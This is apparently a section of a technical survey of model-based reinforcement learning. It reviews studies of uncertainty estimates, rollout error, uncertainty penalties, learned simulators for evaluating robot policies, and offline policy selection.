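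RWM-U's other uncertainty, the variance that each head predicts for its own output, has a more basic flaw. During training, the code draws a sample $\mu+\sigma\xi$ from the predicted distribution, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, and penalises its squared distance from the recorded outcome $y$. On average this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\xi-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+2(\mu-y)\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\xi]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

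This loss is smallest at $\sigma=0$, whatever the data. The likelihood loss that Chua and colleagues used doesn't have this problem, because a small $\sigma$ gives a high loss wherever the prediction is wrong.

In a test with known noise, the released loss produced noise estimates 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss estimated the noise level correctly. In the released model, each head's predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its one-step prediction error. This loss would produce small values on any robot, although Li and colleagues took them as a sign that their robot has little noise. Their penalty uses only the disagreement between the heads, so the flaw did not affect it, but MOPO's formula would give almost no penalty on this model.

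Switching the quadruped's model to the likelihood loss stopped the collapse, but the predicted noise was then almost the same for every input, so the estimate wasn't useful.

### More accurate at one step, less accurate at a hundred

Most tests of dynamics models measure one-step error, which Singh shows can be badly misleading. Singh compared *teacher forcing*, which trains a model to predict each step from the true previous state, with Li and colleagues' training on eight-step rollouts. Each method was run on five splits, each holding out two of the ten episodes, with three random seeds per split. The first two rows of the table give the error relative to the eight-step version, so a number below 1 means a smaller error. The last row gives the share of a model's advantage over a no-change forecast that remains after deleting the smallest 30% of its weights.

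| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Error with one-step training windows | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Advantage left after deleting weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

At 368 steps, the eight-step version did better than the teacher-forced one on all ten held-out episodes. From step 29 on, the teacher-forced version was worse than assuming that nothing changes. Both versions tracked the robot's position poorly. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the eight-step version misplaced it by 0.51 metres and the teacher-forced one by 0.84, while assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 metres.

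The reversal occurs because the length of the training windows affects whether small errors grow or shrink as the model runs. Singh started two copies of a model from almost the same internal state and measured how fast they drifted apart. With one-step training windows, the gap grew at 0.61 per second, which multiplies a small deviation by 3.4 over two seconds. With eight-step windows, it shrank at 0.43 per second, which leaves 42% of the deviation after two seconds. A one-step test never feeds the model's own errors back into it, so it can't detect this difference.

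However, a model that damps small deviations isn't necessarily accurate. At 100 steps, 17 models in Singh's main comparison did worse than a forecast of no change, and 15 of them had a growth rate of zero or below. The released model has low errors even though it amplifies small deviations, with a growth rate of 0.70 per second.

### Alarms during a rollout

An estimate that ranks errors well might still fail as an alarm. Singh looked for a signal that would show, during a rollout, when the model had become worse than assuming no change. One candidate was whether the predicted joint angles moved as the predicted joint speeds implied. It scored 0.54, about the same as guessing, which scores 0.5. The growth rate, read at each step, scored 0.50. Counting steps scored higher than both, at 0.64.

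Singh then allowed the rollout a fixed number of resets to the true state. Resetting when the joint check raised an alarm left 10% more error at 368 steps than resetting on a fixed schedule. Resetting based on calibrated ensemble disagreement also did worse than the schedule. A rank correlation of 0.90 over whole rollouts evidently doesn't make disagreement a good signal for when to reset.

### Policies that should have walked

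The hardest test for any measure of a learned simulator is whether a policy trained in that simulator can walk. Singh had no robot, so Singh built a physics model of ANYmal D by hand. Li and colleagues' released policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model. Singh then trained policies in 33 learned simulators and ran them in the physics model.

The simulators Singh rebuilt from the released recording were accurate on held-out episodes but useless for training policies. Policies trained in three of them fell in every episode, although their imagined returns were roughly twice that of a policy trained in the released model. The recording contains no falls, and at most 0.2% of the simulators' imagined episodes ended in a fall. The failed policies also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than Li and colleagues' policy.

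More data did not solve this. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model and trained new simulators on them. One simulator predicted the physics model more accurately than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but Li and colleagues' policy fell in 39% of the episodes imagined in this simulator and in none of those imagined in the released model. In another simulator, a new policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step, because the disagreement penalty outweighed the reward for walking. Singh partly attributes these problems to design mistakes, such as scaling the state variables differently from the released code and training for too few passes over the data.

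The last experiment gradually changed the released model by fine-tuning copies of it on data from the physics model. All 18 copies that Singh tested had lower errors than the original at 1 and 8 steps, yet 13 of them produced failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 optimiser steps were enough to produce a failing policy. The three simulators with the lowest error at 1 step all produced failing policies, and so did the three with the lowest error at 8 steps.

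Running Li and colleagues' policy inside each simulator worked better. In those runs, the heads' disagreement and how well the policy followed its commands each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. Disagreement may simply have reflected how far each copy had moved from the original. It may also have caused the failures, because under the same penalty, walking earns less reward in a simulator whose heads disagree more.

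Singh fixed the main statistical tests in advance, and they did not settle whether any prediction error or consistency check predicts walking. All the simulators that produced walking policies were derived from the released model, and even their policies were immature after 500 updates. For the nine simulators tested first, the best policies still fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. The audit covers one robot with one gait, on simulated data, and no other group has reproduced it. The finding about the variance loss is the most secure because it follows from the formula.

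### When imagined states drift back to familiar ones

Singh's robot model predicts measured quantities such as joint angles. *Latent* dynamics models, such as the one Nath and colleagues calibrated, instead predict a compressed vector for each camera image. A common design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer family of algorithms uses. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement in such models grows with their error.

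The experiments used RSSMs trained on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. All the experiments were repeated with a variant whose latent vector consists of discrete categories. Five extra networks predicted the next latent vector, and their disagreement was calculated with the same measure that MACURA uses.

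For every run, Berger and colleagues picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and used the learned model to predict ten 50-step rollouts from each. A decoder converted the latent vectors into body positions. The researchers then executed the same actions in the true simulator and measured how far the predicted positions were from the real ones.

The position error grew along rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement among the five networks stayed low in rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error remained. Disagreement fell because the imagined states had drifted back to regions that the training data contain. For example, if the real walker has fallen over but the imagined one has recovered and is running, every further imagined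 step looks like ordinary running, so the five networks' predictions agree even though the model is completely wrong about where the body is.

Imagined rewards were also too high on average across 5,000 rollouts per task. Late in training, the familiar states are mostly ones that a successful policy visits, so a rollout that drifts toward them collects rewards the real system would not give.

Part of the fall in disagreement was to be expected, because states selected for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The result for familiar starts doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying because disagreement never rose at all. An inaccurate decoder is also an unlikely explanation, because the same decoder gave accurate positions when the model received fresh images at every step.

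Berger and colleagues' evidence for the drift itself is a set of two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which they describe as qualitative. They show the results as curves and report no correlation to compare with Singh's 0.90. For contrast, they used one ensemble that predicts measured states rather than latent ones, on half-cheetah. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, and disagreement stayed high.

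### Estimating how much experience supports a step

Berger and colleagues suspect that a better estimate alone can't fix this. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) respond with an estimate that doesn't use disagreement. Their Lucid World Model, which is for latent models with discrete categories, estimates how much experience supports each imagined step and keeps a record of poorly supported steps for the rest of the rollout.

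An ordinary model of this type outputs a probability for each category. The Lucid World Model outputs an amount of evidence $e_i\ge0$ for each of $K$ categories. With total evidence $S=\sum_i e_i$ and a constant $W$, usually 2, it computes

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S},\qquad P_i=(1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S}+\frac{u}{K}.$$

$P_i$ is the predicted probability, and Wen and colleagues call $u$ the *doubt*. If a situation with three possible outcomes has occurred eight times, and the outcomes followed 6, 2 and 0 times, then $S=8$, the doubt is 0.2 and the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. With no experience, the doubt is 1 and all outcomes are equally likely. DreamerV3, the standard model in this family, in effect fixes the doubt at 0.01 everywhere, which is equivalent to having observed every situation 198 times.

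Fitting the predictions to data doesn't determine $S$, because different amounts of evidence can give the same probabilities. Wen and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that pulls all evidence toward zero, so that it stays above zero only where recorded transitions require it. They prove that, for a table with a separate entry for each situation, the doubt is 1 for anything never tried and, for everything else, no lower than the number of observations justifies. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, which share parameters across situations.

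Each imagined step with doubt $u$ has a *trust* of $\tau=(1-u)/0.99$, and the trust in a rollout is the product of the trusts so far, $C_n=\tau_1\tau_2\cdots\tau_n$. If the doubt is 0.4 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 elsewhere, the product falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, then stays there. Trust in a rollout that passes through unfamiliar states therefore doesn't recover when the rollout returns to familiar ones, which is the reply to Berger and colleagues.

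In training, lower trust shifts weight from the imagined rewards to the critic's value for the imagined state. Let $\delta_j$ be the largest error in value that the model makes in one step at depth $j$, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the imagined future that the standard method keeps at each step. If the critic is correct, the average error in the training target over $H$ imagined steps is at most

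$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\lambda^j C_j\,\delta_j .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a 10-point error at depth 5 adds 7.4 points to the bound under full trust. In the example above, the same error adds 2.7 points.

The bound assumes a correct critic, and under that assumption it is lowest when the agent trusts nothing beyond the first step, whether or not its doubt about later steps is accurate. Wen and colleagues also prove that a critic trained on imagined rollouts learns the policy's value *in the model*, so the assumption fails where that value differs from the policy's real value, unless real data correct the critic. A second bound allows for an imperfect critic. If the critic is off by 20 points, lowering the trust in a step improves that bound only where the model's later errors average more than 0.2 points per step.

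All the experimental results come from the team itself. They added the method to four published world models and compared it with 17 other estimates. In one test, they opened a maze room that had been sealed during training. The method's doubt was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the world model. For an ensemble of latent predictors, the range was 33% to 83%, and on two of the four models its doubt was usually lower for the new room. The test measured doubt after each new image arrived, so it doesn't show how well the estimates work over long rollouts.

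A second test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured the factor by which each estimate rose. The doubt rose by the largest factor in all 16 combinations of model and task, though in one of them the factor was 1.15, against 1.14 for the runner-up. But this factor depends on an estimate's zero point. If an estimate goes from 0.01 to 0.03, the factor is 3. If 1 is added to the same estimate, the factor is 1.02, although both versions rank every situation in the same order.

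In the most relevant test, Wen and colleagues measured prediction error directly. They had the model predict 15 steps ahead from each of 480 real states per run, discarded the least trusted fifth of the steps, and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. They compared only steps at the same depth, so that a method gained no advantage by discarding late steps. Over ten runs, discarding by trust lowered the average error by 11.0%, compared with 6.8% for the doubt of a single step and 3.6% for the entropy of the prediction. Taking earlier steps into account therefore gives a real but modest gain. The test didn't include ensemble disagreement.

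Agents can also use the estimate to make decisions. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent that used trust to choose between imagined futures died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps instead of 4.08, over 50 random seeds. In a single maze run, an agent that turned back when the doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

### What the type of model changes

For models that predict measured states, Lu and colleagues and Singh agree that disagreement ranks errors usefully, though Singh adds that its size can't be trusted. For latent models, Berger and colleagues find that even the ranking breaks down over a long rollout. These findings are compatible because each estimate covers only the next prediction from the current imagined state. In RWM-U, the estimate grew along with the accumulated error, but in an RSSM, the estimate shrank as the imagined states became ordinary again. Whether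 disagreement tracks accumulated error therefore depends on which states a model's rollouts reach when they are wrong.

Singh's measurements do not rule out the same failure in models of measured states. The rank correlation of 0.90 comes from rollouts under recorded actions, whereas a policy that exploits the model chooses its own actions. Lu and colleagues tested such policies and found that the estimates ranked errors less accurately on one of two robots, but they measured only fresh errors.

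Wen and colleagues disagree with Berger and colleagues about whether a better estimate can fix latent models, but Wen and colleagues' experiments don't yet answer the objection. Their plots of imagined states leaving the training data come from random actions, which keep pushing a rollout into unfamiliar states, whereas Berger and colleagues let a trained policy choose the actions. Remembering doubt from earlier steps helps when a rollout begins somewhere unfamiliar, but not when it starts from a familiar state and goes wrong through steps that each look familiar, because no step then lowers the trust by much. In practice, trust falls as a rollout gets longer even if every step is equally familiar, so over such a rollout it partly reflects the number of steps taken. At an average doubt of 0.096, the level in one trained model, trust drops to about 0.26 after 15 steps.

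## Whether better error estimates give better policies

If we could estimate a model's error correctly at every state and action, MOPO's theorem would guarantee a policy nearly as good as any other policy that stays where the model is accurate. But the guarantee is only a lower bound on performance. A better model or error estimate doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, and experiments since 2020 include many cases where it didn't.

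### Accurate models that control badly

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the mismatch between how a dynamics model is trained and how it is used. Training picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely, while the controller picks the actions with the highest predicted reward, so a higher likelihood does not guarantee more reward. The team trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, and used PETS to plan with each one. Models with a higher likelihood on an expert's recordings tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole state space.

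They also deliberately searched for a bad model, starting from a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. This shows that likelihood can fail to distinguish a useful model from one that controls badly. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because ordinary training would probably never produce this model.

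Part of the mismatch comes from counting errors that don't affect any decision. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared 55 models of a gridworld in which the state variables relevant to the task were known. Planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant variables alone. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. A different task, with different relevant variables, could reverse the ranking of the models. On a real robot, engineers have to work out which variables are relevant.

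Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that planning can fail even when the dynamics model and the value function are both exact, because a planner can sample only a tiny share of the possible plans. If a task offers four actions at each of ten steps and only one is right each time, a random plan succeeds about once in a million tries. They conclude that reducing the critic's tendency to overestimate values matters more than making the model or the value function more accurate.

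The obvious remedy for objective mismatch is to train the model and the policy on the same objective. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) derived a shared objective that is a lower bound on the policy's real return, so improving either the model or the policy raises the bound. An algorithm loosely based on it performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find. This gain is modest, given that objective mismatch was thought to be a fundamental flaw. In a survey of such remedies, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) call the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation "highly nuanced" and cite work in which extra model accuracy helped less and less.

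### Offline methods with the true dynamics

If model error is what limits offline methods, a perfect model should give the best policies. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with MOBILE, then one of the highest-scoring methods with an uncertainty penalty, by replacing its learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. The true dynamics have no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero, and any other uncertainty penalty added to the same training procedure would give the same result. The table averages three D4RL data sets per robot and includes RAVL, the team's own method.

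| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE's walker could barely walk even when the method was given perfect dynamics. The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to keep model errors from accumulating. Suppose the recordings contain positions up to 10 metres along a corridor, a robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and every rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts five steps. The robot can reach 15 metres only on the last step. The critic uses the value at 15 metres to compute its target for 14 metres, but no rollout continues from 15 metres, so no reward corrects that value. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

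If the critic overestimates the value of 15 metres, the policy learns to go there. The error can then compound, because the critic is a network and raising its value at 14 metres usually raises its value at 15 as well. If the value at 15 metres is always 2% higher than at 14, each round of updates multiplies it by $0.99\times1.02\approx1.01$. After a thousand rounds, it is about 17,000 times its starting size.

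Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional task with exact dynamics, where ten-step rollouts also made the values explode. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem. On D4RL, they checked whether model exploitation could explain the exploding values instead. That explanation would have required imagined rewards of around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards.

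This suggests that penalties on the benchmark help partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recordings, where a learned model also tends to be more uncertain, so a penalty on uncertainty discourages the policy from heading for them. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and this protection weakens. RAVL deals with the critic directly by training several critics and using the lowest of their values, which is cautious wherever they disagree. Without any estimate of model error, it averaged 77.3 on the 12 D4RL data sets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

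MOPO's lead over unpenalised MBPO on D4RL is therefore weaker evidence about model error than it seemed. But Sims and colleagues point out that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, and they describe model error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty in other settings. Their explanation also applies only to methods that cut rollouts short and use a critic to estimate the value of the rest.

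Longer rollouts are another way to limit the damage. After $H$ imagined steps, the critic's value enters the target with weight $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this weight is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called NEUBAY. It uses ensemble disagreement only to decide when to stop a rollout, by default when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. The policy uses the history so far, so it can adapt if the real system differs from some of the models. The table shows NEUBAY's average score on the 12 D4RL data sets when a single setting is changed from its default.

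| Setting | Values tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the recordings | 100, 99.9, 99, 90 | 80.1, 69.6, 45.1, 22.5 |
| Weight of an added uncertainty penalty | 0, 0.2, 1, 5 | 80.1, 80.4, 73.1, 57.4 |
| Number of models in the ensemble | 100, 20, 5 | 80.1, 71.6, 65.9 |

Trusting the model less made the policy much worse, because stopping rollouts earlier gave the critic more influence and its values became inflated. A small penalty made no difference on average, and a large one made the policy worse. The effect of ensemble size is some evidence that better uncertainty estimates help. However, larger ensembles also produce more varied imagined experience, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

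NEUBAY averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of the best penalised method in the comparison. Like most teams in this field, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per data set in the true environment.

### Avoiding uncertainty instead of obstacles

An engineer may also want to use disagreement as a warning of danger. Wang (2026) tested this in simulation in *Learning from World Feedback*, an ICML workshop paper. A robot crosses a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances with a 32-beam lidar but can't observe the obstacles' motion directly. A planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions, predicts where each one leads, and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score adds the distance left to the goal, a small penalty for effort, and a weighted risk signal.

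Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and compared four risk signals: disagreement, the smallest predicted lidar distance, the predicted time until an obstacle comes too close, and the output of a small network trained on records of past collisions. Each cell of the table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision, with the same starting positions and obstacles throughout.

| Risk signal | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
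|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Disagreement failed because it was almost uncorrelated with closeness to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.11 overall and −0.06 near moving obstacles, which are easy to predict once the lidar detects them. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps, where disagreement was low and collisions were likely.

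There is strong evidence that disagreement did worse than the collision signals, but weaker evidence that it did worse than no signal. Collisions rose from 52 (26%) with no signal to 68 (34%) with disagreement. If the episodes were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Using the same episodes for every signal makes the comparison more sensitive, but Wang gives a significance test only for disagreement against the learned predictor.

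The planner's objective also had no term for collisions. With the disagreement weight set to zero, the robot had no incentive to avoid obstacles, so disagreement had to substitute for the missing term. In MOPO, the reward would account for collisions, and the penalty would only have to discount predictions that may be wrong. Wang's result is a good argument against using disagreement to detect hazards, but it doesn't test whether MOPO's penalty would help a planner whose objective already discourages collisions.

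In the same arena, Wang compared four models whose prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two. Three of them led to similar rewards and to collision rates between 12% and 18%. The fourth, an ensemble of three networks, had the second-lowest error but collided in 38% of episodes. (Similar here means within 1 unit of reward, about a quarter of the usual range, which is a generous margin.)

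Wang attributes this to hidden factors, such as an obstacle the robot can't see, that shift the predictions for all candidate plans in much the same way. If two plans have true scores of 10 and 12 and the model adds 5 to both, the planner still chooses correctly. Removing the extra 5 would make the model far more accurate but wouldn't change the planner's choice.

Wang limits the claims to partially observed tasks with abrupt costs, where a slightly different movement turns a safe step into a collision. Wang writes that accuracy and planning quality are correlated in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics, and that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly there. That is plausible, but none of the paper's six robustness checks uses a fully observed task.

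### Learned simulators as judges of policies

People also use learned simulators to test finished policies. This seems easier than training policies in them, because the simulator only has to rank the policies correctly, and no training process is favouring policies that benefit from its errors. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe for optimising them.

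The evidence that such rankings match real outcomes is encouraging but limited. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) cites WorldGym, a learned simulator for robot manipulation, as showing that rankings in simulation can correlate with real outcomes. But even a high correlation can be of limited use. Suppose a simulator always ranks five good policies above five bad ones but orders the policies within each group at random. Its average rank correlation with the truth is 0.76, but it can't help a developer who has already discarded the bad policies choose among the good ones.

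In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) studied where a world model's predicted return goes wrong. They had world models of 26 Atari games each predict 60 steps under recorded actions, so that the real outcome was known. A separate network estimated rewards and game endings from the screen images. Liu and Tang then replaced the predicted images at a few steps with the real ones and measured how much this reduced the error in the return.

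The error was concentrated in the few steps around a reward or the end of a game. Across 44 combinations of model and game, correcting those steps removed a median of 70% of the error, while correcting the same number of random steps removed 17%. In the game Freeway, correcting fewer than 3 of the 60 steps removed 69% of one model's error.

The images at these steps looked no worse than those at other steps, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors removed only 15%. An estimate of image error would have identified the wrong steps, because a model can predict almost the whole screen correctly and still miss the one contact that scores a point.

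These steps also determine which plan looks best. Liu and Tang used the models to rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. Restoring the real images around rewards and endings improved the ranking in all seven combinations of model and game that were reliable enough to judge. This requires the real images, so it can help diagnose a model but can't repair it. As a repair, they tried a diffusion network, a type of image generator. On Pong, it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of plans from 50%, no better than guessing, to 61%.

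Oefinger and colleagues propose that a learned simulator should pass a series of checks before anyone treats its evaluation of a policy as evidence that the policy is safe.

| Level | What the simulator's developers have to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The imagined world looks realistic and stable |
| 1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| 2 | The simulator is valid within stated conditions and up to a stated horizon, and refuses to judge outside them |
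| 3 | Developers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the policy |
| 4 | Results in the simulator predict real results within the stated conditions |

They applied parts of the first three levels to two driving simulators, Vista and Epona. The simulator with the better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions, which supports separating the first two levels. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. Level 2 also depends on detecting unfamiliar situations. They suggest using conformal prediction or ensemble disagreement for this, but both can miss errors outside the data. Level 4 is the most convincing check because it compares the simulator with reality, but it requires real trials.

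### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

A few real trials can do more than approve or reject a simulator. They can also correct its scores. Suppose a simulator runs a policy from $N$ starting situations, with scores $X_i$, and the real robot runs it from $n$ situations, with scores $Y_j$. The simulator also runs the policy from those $n$ situations, with scores $X_j$. The corrected estimate is

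$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-X_j).$$

The second average measures the simulator's error. Suppose the policy succeeds in 85% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 40 real trials it succeeds 24 times, while the simulator predicts 32 successes from the same starting situations. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 20 points, so the corrected rate is 65%. If the starting situations for the 10,000 runs and the 40 trials come from the same distribution, this estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is.

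Its precision depends on whether the simulator succeeds and fails in the same situations as the real robot. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $X_j$ and $Y_j$, and suppose both have variance $\sigma^2$. With many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is about $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. Real trials alone give $\sigma^2/n$, so the correction improves on them only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Multiplying every simulated score by $\rho$ avoids this problem and lowers the variance to

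$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this technique a *control variate*. The table shows its effect with 40 real trials of a policy that succeeds about half the time, assuming $\rho$ is known.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 95% margin of error | Real trials needed without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±15.5 points | 40 |
| 0.5 | ±13.4 | 53 |
| 0.7 | ±11.1 | 78 |
| 0.9 | ±6.8 | 211 |

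A mediocre simulator therefore saves few real trials. The relevant correlation is across runs of a single policy. A simulator can rank ten policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which runs of a given policy will fail, and then it saves no real trials. The correction is valid only for the policy that ran on the real robot, so it stops being valid as training changes the policy.

### Tuning without real trials

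To choose a penalty's weight offline, a developer has to pick the best of several trained policies from recordings alone. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove that picking the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating each policy's return, even though picking requires only the order of the returns.

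The proof turns any method for choosing between policies into a method for measuring a policy's return. Suppose the return lies between 0 and 100. The proof adds an option that ends the task immediately with a known reward of 50, and the method chooses between the policy and this option. If it chooses the policy, the return is at least about 50, and the next option has a reward of 75. If it chooses the option, the return is at most about 50, and the next option has a reward of 25. Seven choices narrow the return to a range less than 1 point wide, so a method that could choose reliably from little data could also measure returns reliably from little data.

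In the worst case, the number of recorded episodes needed for measuring grows like $A^{H-1}$ for a task with $A$ actions and $H$ steps. With four actions and ten steps, that is 262,144 episodes, not counting the extra ones needed for accuracy. The number falls sharply if the recordings contain what every candidate policy would do and the learner's critic can represent those policies' values, but a developer usually can't check either condition.

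The difficulty also appears on ordinary benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies with Conservative Q-learning, varying how long they trained and how pessimistic the method was. They estimated each policy's return from recordings with fitted Q evaluation, a standard method that trains a critic for a fixed policy. The estimates scored 0.12 on the game Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. These results cover one evaluation method on two games, and other methods may do better. Some methods, such as COMBO, include a rule for choosing the weight from recordings, but Liu and colleagues note that such rules are usually specific to one algorithm and come without guarantees.

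Most published scores for offline methods come from tuning the weight in the true environment. They measure performance with a well-chosen weight, which may be much higher than a developer would get offline. A few real trials help far more with this choice than better theory does. Testing five candidate weights with 40 trials each takes 200 runs, which can be done in an afternoon on a robot that can fall safely. The number of runs doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the task.

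### Where penalties did help

Some policies needed a penalty, including those for Li and colleagues' walking robots. NEUBAY doesn't need penalties on average, but adding one raised its score on a data set of a half-trained hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8.

These cases differ most clearly from Wang's arena in whether the recordings cover the danger. The real quadruped's recordings contain no falls, so a policy that stays close to them also avoids falls. The arena's recordings are full of obstacles, which the model predicts well, so staying where the model is confident does nothing to prevent collisions. If the recordings contain some failures, a developer can test a signal before training. Wang recommends measuring how well it separates failures from successes on held-out data. In the arena, the signals ranked in the same order on this measure as they did in preventing collisions.

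The quality of the recorded behaviour matters too. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and 100 plays. The recordings show that the first machine pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. A large enough penalty makes the player stick with the first machine and win about 50 times. Another player tries the second machine ten times and then plays whichever is better. This player wins about 80 times if the second machine pays out 80% of the time, and about 47 times if it pays out 20% of the time. Trying the worse machine loses this player only about three wins, but a robot that fails once on a staircase might not be able to try again.

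Their benchmark results partly fit this picture. Heavy penalties made NEUBAY much worse on 6 of 8 data sets with poor behaviour. Without a penalty, it was among the best methods on 5 of 7 data sets with mediocre but varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre and narrow behaviour. Pessimism thus seems most useful when the data cover a narrow range of reasonable behaviour, because that behaviour is worth staying close to and the data contain little information about anything else.

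There is at least one exception, AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Most of its data sets belong to the narrow group. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty cut its average score from 43.2 to 5.0. The timing of rewards may explain this. A walking robot receives a reward at every step, which can outweigh a small penalty. The robot in the maze is penalized at every step but receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so a long route through slightly uncertain states can score lower than staying at the start.
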